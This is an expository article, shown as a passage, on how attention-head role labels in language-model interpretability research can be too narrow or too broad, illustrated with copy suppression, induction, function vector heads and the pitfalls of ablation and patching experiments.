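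Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line width head is involved in superposition. The answer would matter to anyone who wanted to remove one of the head's behaviours and keep the others. In the example with brackets and names, subtracting *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ from the matrix stops the head from passing on anything about brackets and doesn't change what it writes about names. If the model had spread the bracket operation over five heads, the same change to one head would remove only part of the operation.

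## Names that are too narrow and names that are too broad

A head can have several names but only one role. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers described head 10.7 of GPT-2 small in at least four ways, each based on a different task. In the IOI task it is a negative name mover, because it lowers the logit of the correct name. On repeated random tokens it lowers the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, so it is also called an "anti-induction head". *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists it as a "negative head" in a factual recall task about countries, and *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports that it supports the true answer when the prompt contains a false one.

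McDougall and colleagues argued in 2023 that the first two names describe a single operation, which they call copy suppression. Their account also turned out to fit the tasks about facts.

### Copy suppression in three steps

In the phrase "All's fair in love and war", copy suppression works as follows:

1. After "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, "love".
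2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending from "and" back to "love".
3. Its output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the leading candidate.

Without the head, GPT-2 small continues the phrase with "love and love", according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanied the paper.

In IOI, the earlier components are the name movers, which predict "Mary". On repeated random tokens, they are induction heads. The copied token is the right answer in both tasks, so a head that suppresses copying can only do harm. In ordinary text, however, copying is often a mistake. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model tends to predict "Adobe" when the next word is "passwords", and head 10.7 helps by making "Adobe" less likely. The name "negative name mover" is therefore too narrow. It is also misleading about the head's value to the model, since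 the head reduces the loss on average.

If the two older names describe one operation, heads that are strongly negative in one task should be strongly negative in the other. McDougall and colleagues found this correlation across several models, and in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first in both tasks.

The researchers then sampled predictions on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They drew from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit. A prediction counted as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's ten leading candidates just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. About 80% of the sample qualified.

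It is less clear why training produces such a head. Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. This has some support, since head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. But the drop in overconfidence could be a side effect of correcting earlier heads that copy too readily. McDougall and colleagues prefer "copy suppression head" to "calibration head" because they have evidence that the head suppresses copying but only theories about why it does so.

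### What the weights show

To study the OV circuit, the researchers calculated what head 10.7 would write if it attended to only one token, and did this for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. The exceptions were largely function words such as "of" and "their". A model has little reason to copy these words, because seeing "of" once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again.

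This kind of calculation could describe situations that never arise, so the researchers repeated it on OpenWebText. In 78.24% of the pairs of positions where the head's attention was above 10%, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed.

For the QK circuit, they represented the prediction of a token by using the direction that the output layer uses to score that token as the query. The residual stream points along this direction when the model is about to predict the token. They compared each query with the keys for every token in the vocabulary, and in 95.72% of cases the best match was the key for the same token. So when the model is about to predict "love", the head usually attends to earlier instances of "love".

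GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score its outputs, so the head might simply match words that resemble the current word, regardless of what the model predicts. To test this, McDougall and colleagues built the queries from the current token instead of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which supports their account.

### An ablation that keeps only one mechanism

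The weights show that head 10.7 can suppress copies, but not how much else it does. To find out, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

The researchers restricted the sum of vectors that makes up the head's output in two ways. On the QK side, they kept only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next, and replaced the others with averages. They obtained these probabilities with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream in a middle layer into logits as if it came from the final layer. On the OV side, they kept only the part of each vector that lowers the logit of the token it came from. In the example, only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love" remains.

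They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability that the intact model gives to token *i* and *qᵢ* is the probability after the ablation. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If *D*_CSPA is the average divergence under the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, and *D*_MA is the average when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect, then

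share of the effect explained = 1 − *D*_CSPA / *D*_MA

If mean ablation gives an average divergence of 0.1 and the preserving ablation gives 0.0231, the preserving ablation has kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the predictions, which is the share the researchers found.

| What the ablation restricts | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Only what the head writes (OV) | 81.1% |
| Only which tokens it draws on (QK) | 95.2% |
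| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, in the 1% of predictions where removing the head matters most | 88.1% |

The measure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, which is reasonable because most of the head's effect on the loss was direct.

The same kind of ablation also kept more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 still scored highest, but its 76.9% should be compared with a baseline well above zero.

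The share also depends on the measure. When the researchers used the average change in loss instead of the divergence, they could explain 82% of the head's effect. But the head hurts almost as many predictions as it helps, and these changes cancel out in an average. When the researchers counted the size of each change regardless of direction, the share fell to 45%. The low figure comes mostly from the many predictions on which the head has little effect, since the share was 73.3% in the 1% with the largest changes.

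### The missing 23.1% and the question of when

Some of the missing effect probably comes from the head suppressing variants of the attended token, which the OV part of the ablation discards. In 42% of the pairs of positions the researchers examined in OpenWebText, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would describe the head better, so even their broader name is slightly too narrow.

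More importantly, the account doesn't predict when the head acts or how strongly. The preserving ablation takes the head's attention weights from the real model, so it already includes this information. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention from the predicted tokens alone and left the OV circuit intact. This explained only 25% of the effect. They raised that to 61% by including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

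Even then, 57 of 6,000 predictions differed substantially from those of the intact model. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers conclude that their method failed to identify when copy suppression should happen, and that the head was probably not doing something unrelated. That seems plausible, but something else in the residual stream clearly influences the head's attention, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

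### A prediction about true statements

*Competition of Mechanisms* used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small usually copies "Indonesian". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 counteract this by attending to "Indonesian" and lowering its logit, without raising the logit of "English". Copy suppression gives this result because "Indonesian" is the word the model is about to copy. That word is also false here, so a researcher who saw only these prompts might conclude that the heads suppress falsehoods.

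The two descriptions make different predictions when the stated answer is true. If the first sentence correctly says "English", a head that suppresses falsehoods should not suppress that answer, but a copy suppression head should. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by scaling the two heads' attention to the stated answer.

On the original prompts, which contained false statements, multiplying the attention by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When the researchers replaced the false statements with true ones, GPT-2's rate of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Strengthening similar heads in Pythia-6.9B by a factor of ten also brought its rate below 70%, mostly because the model answered "the" or "also".

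A tenfold increase puts a head far outside its normal range and might disrupt the model in other ways. But the number of true answers fell steadily as the factor rose, even at smaller factors, so copy suppression explains the result better. The result is also stronger evidence than an example chosen to fit the theory, because McDougall and colleagues published their description before anyone tried these prompts.

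The original gains also depended less on recalling facts than they seemed to. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, so the model could copy it. When the attention was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts and in only 23% of the others. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* provides similar evidence. In its task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 mainly lower the probability of the country in the prompt and don't appear to suppress the answer directly.

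Copy suppression doesn't describe every head involved in choosing between true and false answers. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found two heads, 18.10 and 24.5, that support the false statement for some kinds of answer and the true one for others. Their average effects over the whole dataset were 0.00 and 0.03, so researchers looking only at those averages could easily have dismissed them as irrelevant.

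### The answer selection head

Luger and colleagues suspect that "answer selection head", a name from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, is also too narrow. That work examined multiple-choice questions. When the model is about to answer one, the query contains a feature representing this, which matches a "correct answer" feature in the key, and the OV circuit copies the answer's label to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of explaining attention by pairs of features.

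In ordinary text, the examples that activated the head most included no multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues weren't surprised, because such questions are a small part of the data and a model is unlikely to reserve a whole head for them. They propose that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying which entity is about to come up. On this account, the head copies whatever earlier components have marked as relevant, and picking a multiple-choice answer is one example of this.

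The best evidence is the comparison of key weights, in which the "correct answer" feature landed near features for other kinds of relevant content. In a simplified case, suppose two features have the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a two-dimensional residual stream. If the key weights add the two coordinates, both features become the number 1, so the head cannot distinguish them and will attend to either for the same reason. Luger and colleagues found the same on the query side, where features for being about to produce different kinds of content also landed close together. This counts against the idea that the head has a separate rule for each kind of content.

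They still only lean towards calling the head monosemantic, because they lack a precise description to test and examined only a handful of examples, without a systematic survey. A loose description fits everything they have seen so far, but this is to be expected because loose descriptions fit many cases.

Features for correct answers may not fully explain how models answer even multiple-choice questions. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues, based on Llama 3 models, that such features can't account for the models' ability to answer. One of its two formats gives the options before the question, and a model that processes text from left to right can't mark an option as correct before it has processed the question. The post looked only at heads with large direct effects, so other heads could also contribute to the answer.

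### How wide a net the induction score casts

"Induction head" has the opposite problem. Researchers still assign this name mostly by a head's score on repeated random tokens. For example, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) accepts every head that scores above 0.3 and none that scores below 0.1. A head can qualify while more than two thirds of its attention goes elsewhere, even on a test designed to elicit induction.

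*Some common confusion about induction heads* explains why a high score on repeated random tokens is also weak evidence of what a head does on ordinary text. Random tokens have no grammar, topic or meaning, so continuing the repetition is one of the few ways to predict anything, and a head that does complicated things with real text might fall back on induction.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the induction heads, while 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers. All four are in the top 10% of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying. These two scores are the usual test for induction heads, so two of the best-known name movers also count as induction heads, even though the two groups do different jobs in IOI.

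The induction score can also miss heads that perform induction. In a comment on the post, its author mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores. Nobody had worked out what these heads do, so they might perform a form of induction that appears only in natural text.

### Rhymes, translations and whole words

Some induction heads don't need an exact repetition. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that works on rhymes. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one ending in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The text contains no earlier "gleam", so literal induction would have no match.

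The fuzziness comes from the features in the query and key. In literal induction, the query represents the current token and the key represents the token before the attended one. Here, the query represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in literal induction. Other heads in the model match words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Exact matching is typical of induction heads in early layers, and fuzzy matching is more common in middle layers.

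The rhyme head could still be called an "induction head", just one with a looser test for what counts as a repetition. But some heads also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

To find concept heads, the researchers used words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before "waxwing" was due to recur in one prompt, patched it into another, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" one step later. A head that copies only the next token would affect "w", so a head that raises "ax" before "w" has appeared probably carries information about the whole word. Token heads and concept heads had little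 overlap. In Llama-2-7B, token heads attended more to the next token, and concept heads to the end of the next word.

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B lists of ten words, each followed by the start of a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or the same words again. Removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Without token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could still copy real English words with either kind of head removed, because either kind can do the copying.

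Without its 32 strongest token induction heads, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. For example, it changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped a phrase about pleasure. Removing "the induction heads" could therefore produce quite different results depending on which heads the score selected.

The division isn't perfect. The results for token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and a few heads in Llama-2-7B seemed to do both, such as 11.2, one of the strongest token heads, which also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether token or word. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the name even more broadly. Its "semantic induction heads" attend to the subject of a relation and raise the logit of the object, so they promote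 a different word from the one they attend to.

### Long prefixes and several candidates

Even heads that match exact tokens can follow different rules. Kissane and colleagues compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small, which researchers had both classified as induction heads. The autoencoder features for 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match than 5.5 does. After "A B C … A B", it attends to C because two tokens in a row have recurred.

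To check this without the autoencoder, the researchers used random sequences with repeated prefixes of different lengths. When only one token matched, 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3, and 5.5 scored about 0.7. With two or more matching tokens, 5.1 rose above 0.7. They then took real examples of long matches from OpenWebText and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens just before the prediction, so that only one token still matched. The score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

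This helps explain why head 5.5 is useful in IOI. The first "John" comes after "and" and the second comes after a comma, so only one token matches. That is enough for 5.5 but usually not for 5.1. On the standard test, in which a long sequence repeats exactly, both heads find long matches and the difference between them disappears.

A repeated token can also have more than one continuation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* notes that words such as "San" and "New" are often followed by different words in a single text. The definition of an induction head doesn't specify which continuation the head should attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 mostly attended to the latest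 repetition, and head 6 to the first. Head 4 divided its attention about equally among all of them. Head 7 had a similar pattern but also attended to the surrounding tokens.

When the researchers scrambled the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In a further test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times, in mixed order. All three versions contained the same tokens, so a head that matched only the current token would attend to all of them equally. Most of the heads attended mainly to earlier copies of the same version.

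Saanum and Schulz take this as a sign of learning within the prompt, perhaps driven by prediction errors. Matching longer prefixes could explain much of it, since two tokens in the right order are often enough to identify a version. It would less easily explain why head 7 spread its attention over all versions for the first three repetitions and became selective only later. The study reports attention patterns for a few heads in one model and doesn't test whether the differences affect the model's predictions, but it does show that heads with the same name can attend to different tokens in the same prompt.

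### What the textbook mechanism leaves out

In the standard explanation, induction uses one previous token head and one induction head. This accurately describes the simplest possible version, but real heads use more information, even in tiny models. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this explanation on two induction heads in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks.

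Causal scrubbing replaces everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before. The researchers measured the model's loss on predictions for which induction was likely to help. The loss was 0.160, and replacing the whole output of the two heads raised it to 0.213. They then measured how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

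The textbook account makes three claims. The induction head's query comes only from the current token, its key comes only from what the previous token head copied, and the value it copies comes only from the attended token. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference, but together they recovered 35%. Some researchers who had written about induction heads guessed roughly this figure when the Redwood team described the experiment to them.

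| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Only the textbook mechanism | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other heads in the first layer | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also a correction for heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token | 86% |

The third row fits the evidence from GPT-2 small that some heads match more than one token. The percentages aren't shares of a whole, since a bad hypothesis can score below zero and a good one above 100%. So 35% doesn't mean the textbook account describes about a third of what the heads do. *Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether that account is mostly right with details missing or covers only a small part of their behavior, and treats it as a poor guide to heads in much larger models.

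### When a broader name stops making predictions

McDougall and colleagues replaced two names for head 10.7 with a broader one, and the new description was easier to test. They could measure which token the model was about to predict independently of the head, then check whether the head attended to that token and whether it lowered the token's logit. Either check could have failed, and checks on words like "of" often did.

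"Copies whatever is relevant" is harder to test because any token the answer selection head attends to can count as relevant, unless someone can determine in advance what is relevant. Broadly defining an induction head as one that attends to whatever followed something similar to the current token creates the same problem. This definition would cover "dream" and "gleam", "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists, but most pairs of words are similar in some way.

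The remedy is to specify the similarity for each head. For the rhyme head, the claim would be that it matches vowel sounds at the ends of lines. If that is right, replacing "gleam" with "glow" should greatly reduce its attention to the line break after "dream". A more specific name is less convenient than a single label for the whole family. For example, "long-prefix induction head" applies to 5.1 but not to 5.5. However, Kissane and colleagues were able to use that name to work out which token to change to make 5.1 stop.

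## Which experiments support a role label

Researchers assign role labels on several kinds of evidence, such as the damage from removing a head or its score on random tokens. A good result on one test is often a poor guide to the result on another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four tests of an attention head:

- Necessity: removing the head damages one task more than others.
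- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
- Repair in the same prompt: after the head has been removed, putting back its original output undoes the damage.
- Transfer to another prompt: moving the head's output from a prompt that asks for addition into one that asks for subtraction makes the model add.

None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four, and several passed the first three but failed the last.

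### Three passes and a failure

Quirke studied versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties such as odd or even, the order of dates, and sums with clock times. A set of factual questions served as a control. For each model and kind of prompt, Quirke zeroed heads one at a time and selected the five whose removal did the most specific damage.

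In Qwen, removing the five heads for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, cutting its probability to about 15% of its original value. On every other kind of prompt, the drop was at most 0.486 nats. Restoring the output of head 0.0, the most important of the five, repaired 82% of the damage when done at the prompt tokens but only 6% when done at the answer tokens, so the model needs this head while it reads the question. A classifier given the outputs of Qwen's selected heads also identified the kind of prompt 77 to 91% of the time.

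Quirke tested whether head 0.0 signals which operation to perform on clock times, as this evidence might suggest, by moving the head's output from a prompt that adds hours into a matching prompt that subtracts them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which is consistent with the head carrying an instruction to add. But the increase was larger, at 1.338, when both prompts used the same operation. The patch also raised the scores of impossible answers. The head's output seems to carry general information about the source prompt, with no specific instruction to add.

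Other heads failed in different ways:

| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
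| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | Rose, but about as much in the controls |

Further testing can weaken even the claim that a component is necessary for one task. Quirke's search ranked head 23.12 as the most important for arithmetic in Qwen. Restoring the head's output at the answer's tokens repaired all the damage from ablation, so the head seems to support the answer once the model has worked it out. In a stricter check that counted wrong answers, ablation caused errors on 9.2% of the arithmetic prompts and up to 10% of the control prompts, so "arithmetic head" would be a poor name.

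### What a failed transfer leaves open

Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. Operations may be stored in MLP blocks or spread over several heads, so moving one head's output would miss them.

A failed transfer could also mean that the method can't detect a state that is present. Quirke checked this with a function vector, a direction in the residual stream that represents a task and is estimated from prompts with examples of that task. Adding the vector to prompts that didn't specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Transfers between addition and subtraction resemble this harder case, because the target prompt already states an operation.

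In a second check, Quirke trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract single digits. One run developed a compact internal state for the operation, and in that run the intervention raised the rate of successful overrides from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random change of the same size. The method can therefore override an instruction in principle. But this state was a direction in the residual stream of a toy model, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect such a state in the output of a single head in Qwen. For this reason, Quirke doesn't claim that such heads are absent.

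Transfer is also the wrong test for some labels. "Previous token head", for example, doesn't imply that the head's output could make the model switch tasks. Failed transfers count mainly against labels such as "addition head", which name a task and imply that the head selects it.

### Ablation can understate a role

A head can matter even if removing it does little damage, because later components may compensate, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers and found that other layers made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might have explained the effect because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

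Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. If nothing compensates, removing it lowers the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

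Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so removing a head that had supported the right token raised that token's logit.

Part of the compensation comes from normalization: before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the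 figure as a rough indication.

Another part comes from components that normally cancel some of what earlier ones write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often did much of this cancelling, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

Copy suppression has the same effect. When McDougall and colleagues removed name mover heads from GPT-2 small during the IOI task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had less of a prediction to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Backup name mover heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, then attend to it more and copy it once the name movers are removed. The two suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If 10.7 is removed, the model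 still predicts the token that 10.7 would have suppressed, and 11.10 often suppresses it instead.

The label "backup name mover head" depends on the test. These heads act as backups in the IOI sentences, but Rushing and Nanda found examples in more general text where they move names in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair invalidates most circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even when ablation understates their effect. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline components. They also advise against zero ablation, which tends to change the size of the residual stream more than other kinds of ablation do. Quirke used zero ablation to select heads, but the comparison with other kinds of prompt helps guard against mistaking general disruption for a specific role.

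### A large effect with the wrong label

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help models distinguish the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured performance by how well the distances between a model's representations of the word predicted human ratings of how related its uses were. In Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, head 3.2 gave 76% of its attention on average to the disambiguating word, such as "marinated", and disabling the head's attention hurt performance.

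That isn't enough to justify the name "disambiguation head", because the head's attention depended more on the position of the disambiguating word than on its meaning. When the researchers wrote "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". Head 3.1 still attended to the disambiguating word in these sentences, but it did not do so reliably when a verb or a noun elsewhere in the sentence settled the meaning.

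Pythia-410M had heads that attended to the disambiguating word in all these variations, so the label fits them much better. Yet disabling six of them had only about a thirtieth of the effect found in the smaller model, and no detectable effect in the layer with the best representations. With 384 heads, the larger model may well have others that do similar work. The effect of disabling a head therefore depends on what else in the model can do the same work, and it can be largest for a head whose label is wrong.

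### A patch can create the effect it seems to reveal

Ablation can miss a role that exists, and patching can suggest one that doesn't. The risk arises when researchers patch only a single direction in a component's activation. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the amounts of direction *v* in the activations *a*_A and *a*_B on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

patched activation = *a*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B) *v*

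*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching the activation along a direction *v* from one prompt into another can change the answer as intended even when the model doesn't normally use *v* to produce it. This can happen when *v* is a mixture of two directions. The activation along the first differs between the prompts, but no later component uses it. The activation along the second could affect the answer, but it is the same on both prompts. Patching either direction alone therefore does nothing. When *v* is patched, the difference along the first direction changes the activation along the second to a value it would not otherwise have.

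They illustrate this with a network that copies its input to its output. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output doesn't use the first unit, and the second is zero for every input, so the third alone normally determines the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would be for an input of 5, even though the patch left the third unit unchanged.

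The researchers found the same problem in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass the position of the repeated name to the name movers. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them and contributes little to the task. Patching the whole block between sentences with the names in opposite orders slightly improved the model's performance, increasing the logit difference by 8%. But when the researchers trained a direction inside the block to carry the position, patching that direction alone reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. If the block had been passing on the position through this direction, removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore should have made little difference. Instead, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

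Such directions are easy to find by accident, because many dimensions of an MLP block's activations don't affect its output. This block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so its output weights discard at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations.

Patching a direction can also give a sound result. The researchers trained a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. After a similar correction, the reduction was still 127.5%. The location also fits the earlier evidence that S-inhibition heads write position information there.

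Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that the MLP block does represent the position in two directions that normally cancel out, although the mathematics doesn't rule this out. Their argument suggests that similar directions exist in every MLP block between two components that exchange information, and it is unlikely that all these blocks would represent the information and then cancel it.

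### The choice of criterion changes the labels

Some labels depend on a threshold that researchers choose. Makou and colleagues classified all 1,088 heads in five Pythia models by where they attended in a copying task. A head could count as a previous token head if it gave more than 0.20 of its attention to the token before, as an attention sink if it gave more than 0.30 to the start marker, and as an induction head if it gave more than 0.15 to the relevant earlier token. Halving or doubling these thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. When the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and drew new test sequences, 77% to 87% of the labels stayed the same.

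The definition of the "relevant earlier token" matters too. This classification used the previous occurrence of the current token, which is what a duplicate token head attends to. The standard definition of an induction head uses the token after that occurrence. Under the two definitions, 86.9% of heads received the same label, but most of these must be heads that don't count as induction heads under either definition, because only 2 to 6% of the heads in each model qualified under the first.

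Even the labels in the IOI circuit change with the scoring method. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored the heads of GPT-2 small and kept only two of the four induction heads that Wang and colleagues had listed, 5.5 and 6.9. It also replaced one of their three duplicate token heads, 0.10, with 0.5, but kept another, 3.0. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) ranks 0.5 as the strongest duplicate token head and puts 3.0 in 50th place.

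### Induction heads and function vector heads

Which heads seem to matter for an ability can also depend on how the ability is measured. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Researchers have attributed it both to induction heads and to function vector heads, whose combined output carries a summary of the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

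Researchers gave each attention head a standard induction score and a function vector score. To compute the function vector score, they averaged the head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, inserted the average output, and measured how much more likely the model became to give the right answer. This is a transfer test, so the label "function vector head" rests on stronger evidence than most role labels. But it is an easier test than one where the prompts state a competing task.

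In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score had no overlap with the top 2% by function vector score. In the rest, the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were related, since function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads.

This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy on tasks taught by examples, but some of those heads also had high function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each kind of head while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

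Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Whether induction heads "drive in-context learning" therefore depends on which ability "in-context learning" refers to.

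The two kinds of head are also connected in training. The researchers followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads ("some" elsewhere in the paper) started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

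One explanation is that induction helps these heads learn something more useful, after which they stop performing it. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the heads may be polysemantic and still perform induction, with lower scores because they now attend to other things as well. Yin and Steinhardt object that function vector heads with low induction scores are important too, which is hard to explain if the ability depends on combining both mechanisms. Some individual heads could still do both, though, because the induction score can miss induction on ordinary text.

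### The same head at different checkpoints

Heads can also take over from one another during training, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". In Pythia-14M, disabling head 3.1 hurt the model's ability to distinguish word senses mainly early in training, while disabling head 3.2 hurt it mainly later.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced a similar change in the IOI task. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the wrong name for a time. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions on ordinary text were still improving. Part of the cause was a group of heads that copied the repeated name. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the right name's logit rose relative to the repeated name's.

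In the finished model, head 8.9 does the most to counteract the error. It attends from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. The researchers selected this head at the final checkpoint and followed it back through training:

| Checkpoint of Pythia-160M | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
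| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| Final | 0.934 | −6.22 |

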